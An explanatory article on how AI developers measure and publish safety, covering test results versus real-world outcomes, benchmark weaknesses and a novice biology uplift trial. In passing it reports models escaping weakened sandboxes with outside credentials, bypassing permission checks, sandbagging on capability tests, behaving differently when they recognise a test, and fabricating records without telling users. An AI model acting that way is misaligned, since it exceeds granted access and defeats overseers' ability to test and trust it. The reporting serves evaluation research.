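# Safety metrics published by AI developers: test results and real-world outcomes

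## What AI developers publish about safety

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish evidence about how safe those models are, much of it on the day they release a model. A lot of this evidence is numerical. A developer might report how often its chatbot refused to help with a crime, how many software flaws the model found unaided, or what fraction of users showed signs of distress in a given week. A safety metric is any number a developer offers as evidence about how safe a model is.

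Published safety metrics can describe three different things. A test result is what a model did on prompts or tasks that an evaluator prepared. Behaviour in use is what the model does with real users or in real work, whether or not harm follows. An outcome is what happens to people, property or institutions because someone used the model. Most people who ask whether an AI system is safe are thinking of outcomes, but most published metrics are test results.

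### One example at three levels

The levels can be far apart, as a chatbot's handling of suicidal users shows. The figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update to GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged that 91% of its answers complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians also compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. Across the mental-health topics in the study, clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent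 ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm had become 65% rarer in live conversations, but it did not publish the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and readers would need to know which to judge the danger. OpenAI did publish a prevalence, meaning the share of users or conversations in which something occurs. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society put that at 1.2 million people, on a base of more than 800 million weekly users. Readers can use the prevalence to estimate how many people a bad answer might reach, but not to judge how ChatGPT answered them.

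The announcement also allows a rough comparison between test results and live traffic. On the suicide test, the share of failing answers fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the 65% drop that OpenAI estimated for live traffic. For conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, the drop was 89% on the test and 65% in traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, it was 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. The direction of change was the same in both settings, but the tests overstated the improvement in two of the three cases. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to judge it in both settings, and the live figure for suicide also reflects other safeguards introduced alongside the new model.

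OpenAI gave no figure for what happened to the users afterwards. Some claims about outcomes have come through the courts instead. The Australian Psychological Society reported one family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to take his own life, and OpenAI has disclosed that a California court coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, with more to follow. These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits does not show how often harm occurs. Among a million people a week who write about suicide, some will harm themselves whatever the chatbot answers, and some may be alive because of an answer. To attribute an outcome to the model, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

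Later figures still came from tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. OpenAI had designed these conversations to emulate high-risk situations, and it again gave the improvement without the starting rate.

### From model card to system card

AI developers now publish most test results in system cards, which grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages, with nine sections ranging from the model's details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. They included sample cards for a system that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

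Mitchell and colleagues worried that errors came to light only once a system was in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and colleagues later documented that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to break down test results by group and to choose metrics that reflect a model's potential real-world impact. They compared this to car safety, where testers began to use crash dummies modelled on women only after data from real collisions showed that side impacts caused serious head injuries in women more often than in men.

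Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes some 32,000 of them. But the original format suited models with one narrow job. A large language model produces text in reply to almost any request, and companies sell it inside a product with its own filters and instructions. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 therefore covered changes to the product as well as to the model. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, credits that card with helping to establish the form and argues that these documents, which once described a model, are now also part of the public justification for releasing it. Also in 2023, Anthropic cautioned that many existing test suites were limited indicators of what models can do or how safe they are.

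Developers still use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind published a short model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta called its document for Muse Spark a "Safety & Preparedness Report". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses "model report" as the general term for both model cards and system cards. Whatever the title, the developer writes the document and publishes it with the model.

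### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's conduct when carrying out tasks on a computer, its honesty, its possible welfare and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. The card also includes a little evidence from real work. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it detected the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launching helper programs with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

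A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The developer writes it before any particular release, revises it from time to time, and compares its results against it. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Each framework centers on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it calls for stronger measures. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) from models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). It placed Mythos 5.1 in CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

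Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose as a whole. It can include models that haven't been released to the public. The section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Test results support parts of the argument, while other parts rest on experience with earlier models and on monitoring of use inside the company. The public version is redacted, so outsiders can follow the structure of the argument but can't see all the evidence for it.

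Developers publish incident disclosures days or months after something has gone wrong. A disclosure typically describes what the model or its users did, who was affected and what the company has changed. It can change a safety judgement that a long series of tests had not changed. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

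Threat-intelligence reports describe how people misuse a model, for example for fraud, hacking or propaganda. The developer's investigators write them, usually as a series of cases, and publish them at irregular intervals. The reports cover real events, but only those the investigators detected, so a rise in the number of cases may be due to more misuse or a more thorough search.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

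Test results come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try to elicit its best performance. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the behaviour being tested, or when a user asks for something it should refuse.

Many capability tests are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule so that models can be compared. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Some of these measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

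Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 included both capability and propensity results. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in the capability test, against 81.3% for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled. To measure propensity, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for its predecessor Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

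The two kinds of result go wrong in different ways. A capability score is best read as a minimum, since a model that failed a task might succeed with better instructions, further training or more time. Samadi notes that OpenAI attached this warning to the system card for its o1 model. A propensity score depends heavily on the situation. Most of the sandbox scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping, so 3.1% is not the rate at which Mythos 5.2 would escape in everyday work. (Refusal rates, another common propensity metric, have their own weakness: they count declined requests, not prevented harm.)

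Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes propensity scores less reliable because it may change how the model behaves. Help Net Security reported that the new model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic considers its real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the fall from 21% to 3.1% reflects better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

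### With and without safeguards

A test result also depends on whether the evaluator tested the system with the safeguards that ship with the product (post-mitigation) or without them (pre-mitigation). These safeguards include the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and filters that block certain requests.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn about the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what general users get. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead,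 so testing only the underlying model would miss part of what users get.

Results with and without safeguards are both useful. Meta judged that the chemical and biological abilities of Muse Spark probably fell into a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the remaining risk after them was acceptable. Together, these judgements show how much depends on the safeguards working. Readers can be misled if they mistake one kind of result for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, in which it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the result overstates what a malicious customer could obtain from the finished product. It is a fair guide to what might happen if those safeguards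 failed.

The same distinction applies to the suicide example. Anthropic runs its own tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. It found that some of Mythos 5's responses in these tests had got worse, and it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot service. Other companies that build services on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users would not automatically benefit from that change.

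### Where each document can help

The table lists each kind of document and what it can report. The last row covers announcements on a single subject, such as the OpenAI post on sensitive conversations.

| Document | Test results | Behaviour in use | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Most of the content | Some, largely from use inside the company | Rarely |
| Risk report | As support for an argument | Monitoring of use inside the company | Judged as a risk, seldom counted |
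| Safety framework | None; sets the thresholds | None | Names the harms to prevent |
| Incident disclosure | Only if the event happened during a test | Single events | Single events |
| Threat-intelligence report | Seldom | Misuse that the developer detected | Harm to victims, where known |
| Single-subject announcement | Often | Sometimes, as estimates from live traffic | Rarely |

Most of the safety metrics that developers publish are test results, because developers can produce them before release and repeat the tests on the next model, whereas evidence about outcomes arrives late and is often held by hospitals, courts or the police. Whether a test result can stand in for a measurement of outcomes depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what it is said to measure. It also depends on whether the model behaves with real users as it did on the test, and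 on how much its behaviour changes what happens to them.

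## What a test score can and cannot say about harm

A bad test score hurts nobody by itself. Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of a set of questions about drug doses. Before anyone comes to harm, people have to ask the chatbot such questions in ordinary use, the chatbot has to answer them as badly as it did on the test, and someone has to act on a wrong answer before a pharmacist or a relative catches the mistake. How serious the harm is then depends on the drug. Written as a multiplication:

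expected harm = number of conversations × share in which the situation arises × share of those in which the model behaves badly × chance that the bad behaviour causes harm × severity of the harm

A test score can estimate only one of the quantities that determine harm, the share of relevant conversations in which the model behaves badly. Two models with the same score can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

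Safety engineers in other industries have long defined risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies that standard to 210 published AI safety benchmarks and finds that most fall well short. Of these, 170 cover only known risks that the designers defined in advance. For 166, the main or only result is the proportion of passes and fails. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as evidence of trends, not exact figures. They found the benchmarks by searching research papers, so the counts exclude tests that developers keep private.

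### Whether the test measures the right behaviour

Laboratory scientists are used to worrying about construct validity, or whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what each one measured and what claims that supports. In one example from biology, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, since treated cells contain less of it, but the cells might have been breaking the protein down faster.

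An AI safety evaluator starts with an abstract idea such as fairness, turns it into a set of prompts, and then turns the model's answers into a number. Part of the idea can be lost at each step. Yu and colleagues cite a bias benchmark in which a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model must identify which has had healthy habits recently. Real medical questions include clinical details and require specialist reasoning, so a model's answer to this one may not show how it would respond to an obese patient who asked for advice. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

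A test that scores refusals can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's guidance for test designers, *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate measures only how often the model declines to answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. That model would get a perfect score on a refusal test while leaving people in crisis without support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable an attack. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects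 harmless ones.

When a test produces thousands of answers, developers increasingly use another AI model to decide whether each one is acceptable. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that these automated graders can miss harmful information and favour long answers and models from their own developer. A grader might pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions come straight after it.

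When failures are rare, even a grader with a low error rate can flag more good answers than bad ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a grader that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will flag 90 bad answers and 198 good ones. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, although the true rate is 1%. If the next model gives only 50 bad answers, the same grader flags 45 of them and 199 good ones. The measured rate falls by only 15%, to 2.4%, although the true rate has halved. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts before relying on them, which would show how large these errors are.

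Ryan reports that results can also change depending on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the possible answers. In its criteria for evaluations of user wellbeing, Anthropic advises splitting a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions. This makes grading more reliable and shows readers which part of the answer went wrong.

### Whether the behaviour carries over to real use

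A model that behaves well on a sound test may still behave differently with the public. One reason is that most benchmarks are much shorter than real conversations. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks rely on exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Anthropic points out that in real use, people often extract harmful information gradually. In an example from the guidance, described by Business Standard, a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intent to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

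Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and react to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate answer. This is stricter than grading answers one at a time, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. A model with a 1% chance of a bad answer at each turn, independent of the others, would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations. Real people may also be more persistent, more confused or more inventive than the simulated user.

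A model can also pass a test for reasons that don't benefit real users. If the test questions appeared in its training data, it may recognise them. If the grader rewards superficial signs of caution, the model may learn to produce those signs in training. Anthropic recommends fresh and varied test questions, which are less likely to have appeared in training but make new results harder to compare with old ones.

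### What a clean record can rule out

A test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more trials. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out values of *p* that make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence.

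If users have 1.8 million conversations of the relevant kind, a failure rate of at most 0.03% means at most 540 expected failures, and the true number could be zero. To lower this limit to one expected failure in the same number of conversations, an evaluator would need about 5.4 million trials without a failure.

The rule applies to real use only if the evaluator drew the test prompts at random from the conversations people have. Evaluators rarely do this, so the result can overstate or understate the failure rate in real use. They also often write many versions of a few scenarios. Suppose the 10,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios with 100 wordings each, and the model treats every wording of a scenario alike. The test is then equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the ceiling rises to 3%, or 54,000 failures in 1.8 million conversations instead of 540.

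Evaluators also choose hard cases on purpose, as OpenAI did in its test on suicide and self-harm, so the failure rate on such a test is probably higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge. The margin makes sense where a test leaves out situations that users will meet, but a failure rate from deliberately difficult prompts may already be higher than the rate in real use.

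Random sampling is even less useful when people attack a model deliberately, because they keep trying until something works. If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate misuse, the average failure rate matters less than how much effort a determined person needs to get past the safeguards.

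Even comparisons between models need some indication of how much results vary by chance. Suppose one model fails 12 of 1,000 trials and its successor fails 9. A difference this small would often appear even if the models were equally likely to fail, yet the developer could announce it as a 25% improvement. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends stating the statistical uncertainty with each result and documenting the test settings so that others can reproduce it. Yu and colleagues found an acknowledgment of some form of uncertainty in 198 of the 210 benchmarks, though typically in a disclaimer.

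### Evaluation awareness

More trials do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some of the clues that can reveal a test, including inconsistent responses from software tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem deliberate. Newer models are better at spotting these clues, so they may recognise a scenario as a test when earlier models did not.

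A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make its score too optimistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a related concern from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, called sandbagging, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to do this.

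Tests can also overstate how often a model will ignore warnings. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap is partly due to how models interpret the test's purpose. For example, a model might try to get around a warning that it takes to be part of a puzzle, but obey the same warning in real work. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores had some value for comparing models even though they didn't match the rates in real use.

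Developers try to make tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated Anthropic's tool for automatically testing how models behave in varied conversations, adding measures against evaluation awareness and 70 new scenarios. Anthropic has also built scenarios from real transcripts of work inside the company. It is hard to know whether such changes succeed, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

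### How often the situation arises

Benchmark designers decide how many prompts to write on each subject, and their choices needn't match what people ask. A benchmark might give equal space to hate speech and sexual content even if users ask for one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues therefore weight a model's results by prevalence:

(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The first term is the share of benchmark prompts that the model did not refuse. The second is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR, a 2024 benchmark, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The table shows the formula's results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024 that is now useful only as an illustration. There are two sets of results because the paper's main text and appendix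 assign two of the refusal rates differently.

| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate in the main text | Recomputed result | Refusal rate in the appendix | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.001% | 97.8% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 0.007% | 95.1% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 0.15% | 84.8% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 0.90% | 80.6% | 1.15% |

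In the version of the paper available in August 2026, the main text gives incorrect results for violence and sexual content. It prints 0.0115 (1.15%) for violence and 0.0012 (0.12%) for sexual content, but its own inputs give about 0.0015 and 0.0090. Its results for self-harm and hate are correct. The appendix calculates all four categories correctly, with 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so the main text seems to have swapped the two labels. The main text's printed figures imply that users receive violent content almost ten times as often as sexual content. With either set of refusal rates, exposure to sexual content is actually higher, by a factor of about six using the main text's rates and nearly ten using the appendix's.

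The example still supports the argument for weighting by prevalence. Haiku's refusal rates for violence and sexual content were only about four percentage points apart, yet one estimated exposure is several times the other. Weighting can also change which model looks safer, but only across categories, because within a single category every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more prompts than Haiku across the whole benchmark, 84.4% against 82.7%, but fewer of those about sexual content. If the four categories in the appendix don't overlap, their exposures add up to about 2.0% for Opus and 1.3% for Haiku.

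Even the corrected figures measure exposure, not harm. They estimate how often a user gets an answer to a request that the benchmark's designers wanted the model to refuse. An adult who asks for an erotic story and receives one may come to no harm. The formula also counts every refusal as a success, so self-harm has the lowest exposure in the table, even though a flat refusal can be a failure in that category. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts on the same subject. Finally, WildChat's users may not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

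A second example from the paper uses newer models and accounts for the size of each chatbot's audience. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. When Yu and colleagues weighted the results by severity and by the estimated number of interactions, the potential burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of this difference comes from popularity, since they put ChatGPT's share of the teenage audience at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Per interaction, the potential burden was higher for Claude Sonnet 5, at about 0.52, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34.

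A parent choosing a chatbot would want to know the risk per interaction, while a health ministry would care more about the total. Neither figure is precise. Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers seek advice, and their automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of only 30 items. They present the result as a guide to priorities, not as an estimate of how many teenagers came to harm. Better prevalence figures would have to come largely from developers, who can see their own traffic.

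### How severe the result is

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight. Two models that each fail 10 of 1,000 trials have the same 99% pass rate, even if one wrote ten insults and the other recommended ten fatal drug doses.

Severity grades can separate these cases, but a numbered scale doesn't show how much worse one level is than another. On a scale from 1 to 5, a failure at level 4 may be twice as bad as one at level 2, or a thousand times as bad. Averaging the grades involves an unstated assumption about that difference. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for the grades. Severity grading is more standardised in other fields. Trauma doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, for example, and security specialists grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

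For their mental-health test, Yu and colleagues used an existing clinical scale with four levels and asked experts how to weight them. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at the highest level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. Other experts might have chosen weights that changed the comparison between models. But because Yu and colleagues state the weights, readers can try other values and see whether the conclusion still holds, which they can't do with a plain pass rate.

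### What else stands between a bad answer and harm

A bad answer from a model does not always lead to harm. A filter may block it, the user may ignore it, or it may make little difference because the user could have found the same information elsewhere. A refusal does not always prevent harm either, since the user may turn to another chatbot.

Yu and colleagues estimate the legal liability that a platform could face from a model's copyright failures. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests. They imagine a medium-sized platform that receives 3.6 million requests a year, about 1% of which try to get around the model's safeguards. At that failure rate, the platform would have 216 failures a year. They estimate that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, or fewer than one case every two years. With average damages of $31,591 per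 case, the expected liability is about $14,000 a year, which they report as on the order of $10,000.

The calculation is rough. The 1% covers attempts to get round the safeguards on any subject, so the number that involve copyright should be lower. Legal liability also differs from the losses of writers and artists, most of whom never sue. The damages are uncertain too. At $2.9 million per case, the paper's high-severity figure, the same number of failures would cost the platform more than $1 million a year. The benchmark score is one of five quantities in the calculation, and if each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could in the worst case be wrong by a factor of more than 200. Still, setting out the steps shows which assumptions matter most.

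The steps that follow a bad answer are especially important for biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that tests of chatbots' biological knowledge did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could help amateurs make a weapon. Sceptics of the threat point to physical obstacles, which written tests arguably do little to measure. Epoch AI suggested that settling the matter would probably require studies of people doing physical work with and without AI help. A developer can still reasonably take precautions based on evidence too weak to support an estimate of harm. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had been largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the tests did show that the risk was plausible.

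Some evaluations are designed to cover more of these steps. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts benchmarks, which assess a model's answers, with "contextual" evaluations, which are meant to measure how access to a model affects real-world outcomes. Uplift studies come closer to measuring outcomes than benchmarks do, but they can still miss later steps. A few have made it possible to compare test results with outcomes directly.

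### The case for testing

Despite these limitations, tests are still useful because better evidence usually isn't available before release. A developer that waits for real-world outcomes learns about a failure only after it has harmed people. Tests can reveal the same weakness during training, when the developer can still correct it without exposing the public.

Tests are also repeatable, so an evaluator can give a model the same prompts before and after a change in its training and see what the change did. Live traffic rarely allows such a clean comparison, because the users, their tasks and the product's settings change too. OpenAI adds that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done otherwise. A test can therefore show that one model behaves better than another in particular situations, even when it can't show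 how much harm either will cause.

The case for testing is strongest for catastrophic harms. OpenAI notes that some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic or too consequential to risk in real use. To search for them, it gives AI "auditor agents" large amounts of computing power. The agents vary a model's tasks and surroundings to find conditions under which it misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI was writing about models that act against their developer's intentions, but the argument is at least as strong for deliberate misuse, because no developer could responsibly release a model without safeguards in order to count how many people used it to make a biological weapon.

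Weighting by prevalence helps little when a single successful attack could kill thousands, because very few people will attempt one and nobody knows how many. Evaluators therefore ask whether the model could provide meaningful help at all. If it fails at essential steps even without safeguards, and after a serious effort to draw out its best performance, it probably can't help an attacker much, however many people use it. A poor score on a well-run capability test is therefore more reassuring than a good refusal rate. But a poor score isn't reassuring if the evaluators didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed.

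Testing has its own risks, because evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Ryan reports that after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and paused many evaluations that give models internet access. It added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection.

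## Studies that compared test results with what happened in use

A few research teams have given people AI models and compared their results with those of people who worked without one. Other teams have compared models with human experts. The studies cover laboratory biology, medical advice and persuasion. Most used models that developers have since replaced, so the effect sizes are out of date. The gaps between test results and results in use still matter because developers continue to rely on the same kinds of test.

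### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory virology. The best-known set of these questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed to measure the practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025 and reported that expert virologists correctly answered 22.1% of questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. From these scores alone, a reader might expect a chatbot to make a beginner far better at laboratory work.

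*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that tested that expectation. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models.

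The tasks represented parts of reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier and isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

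Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that gap met the standard. This comparison is less reliable because leaving out people who attended less can make the groups differ in ways that randomisation would have prevented.

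The result does not rule out an effect of the models. The main comparison included nine successes, and two more in the group with AI models would have put that group ahead. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with AI models would finish, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

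Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model to get more information from the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% would succeed with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. This range includes a lower success rate with AI, no change and a large increase. The estimated probability that AI helps at least somewhat was 85.5%.

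The interval makes an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely for these models and users. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with AI models would complete the sequence. They overestimated both rates, and their predicted ratio of 2.25 was well above the estimate from the combined data. Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after they saw how few people had completed the sequence, so it is weaker evidence than a result from the original plan.

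Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. That group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such progress into a finished product, although the trial can't show how often that would happen.

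Several details of the trial help explain why the models helped less than their test scores suggested. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language, whereas a novice must work out what to ask and judge whether the answer is right. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The group with AI models began requesting materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. About 40% of the group with AI models never uploaded an image to a model, although most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

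People who used the models heavily were also no more likely than light users to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants may have lacked skill in prompting. If so, better-trained novices might have gained more, and the trial would understate what a practised user could do. The written tests, by contrast, give too high an estimate of what a beginner can do.

At least one developer now describes the VCT as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, rather than of "end-to-end biological misuse capability" (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026). The Beam model's score covers only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need an image, so it isn't comparable with a score on the full test.

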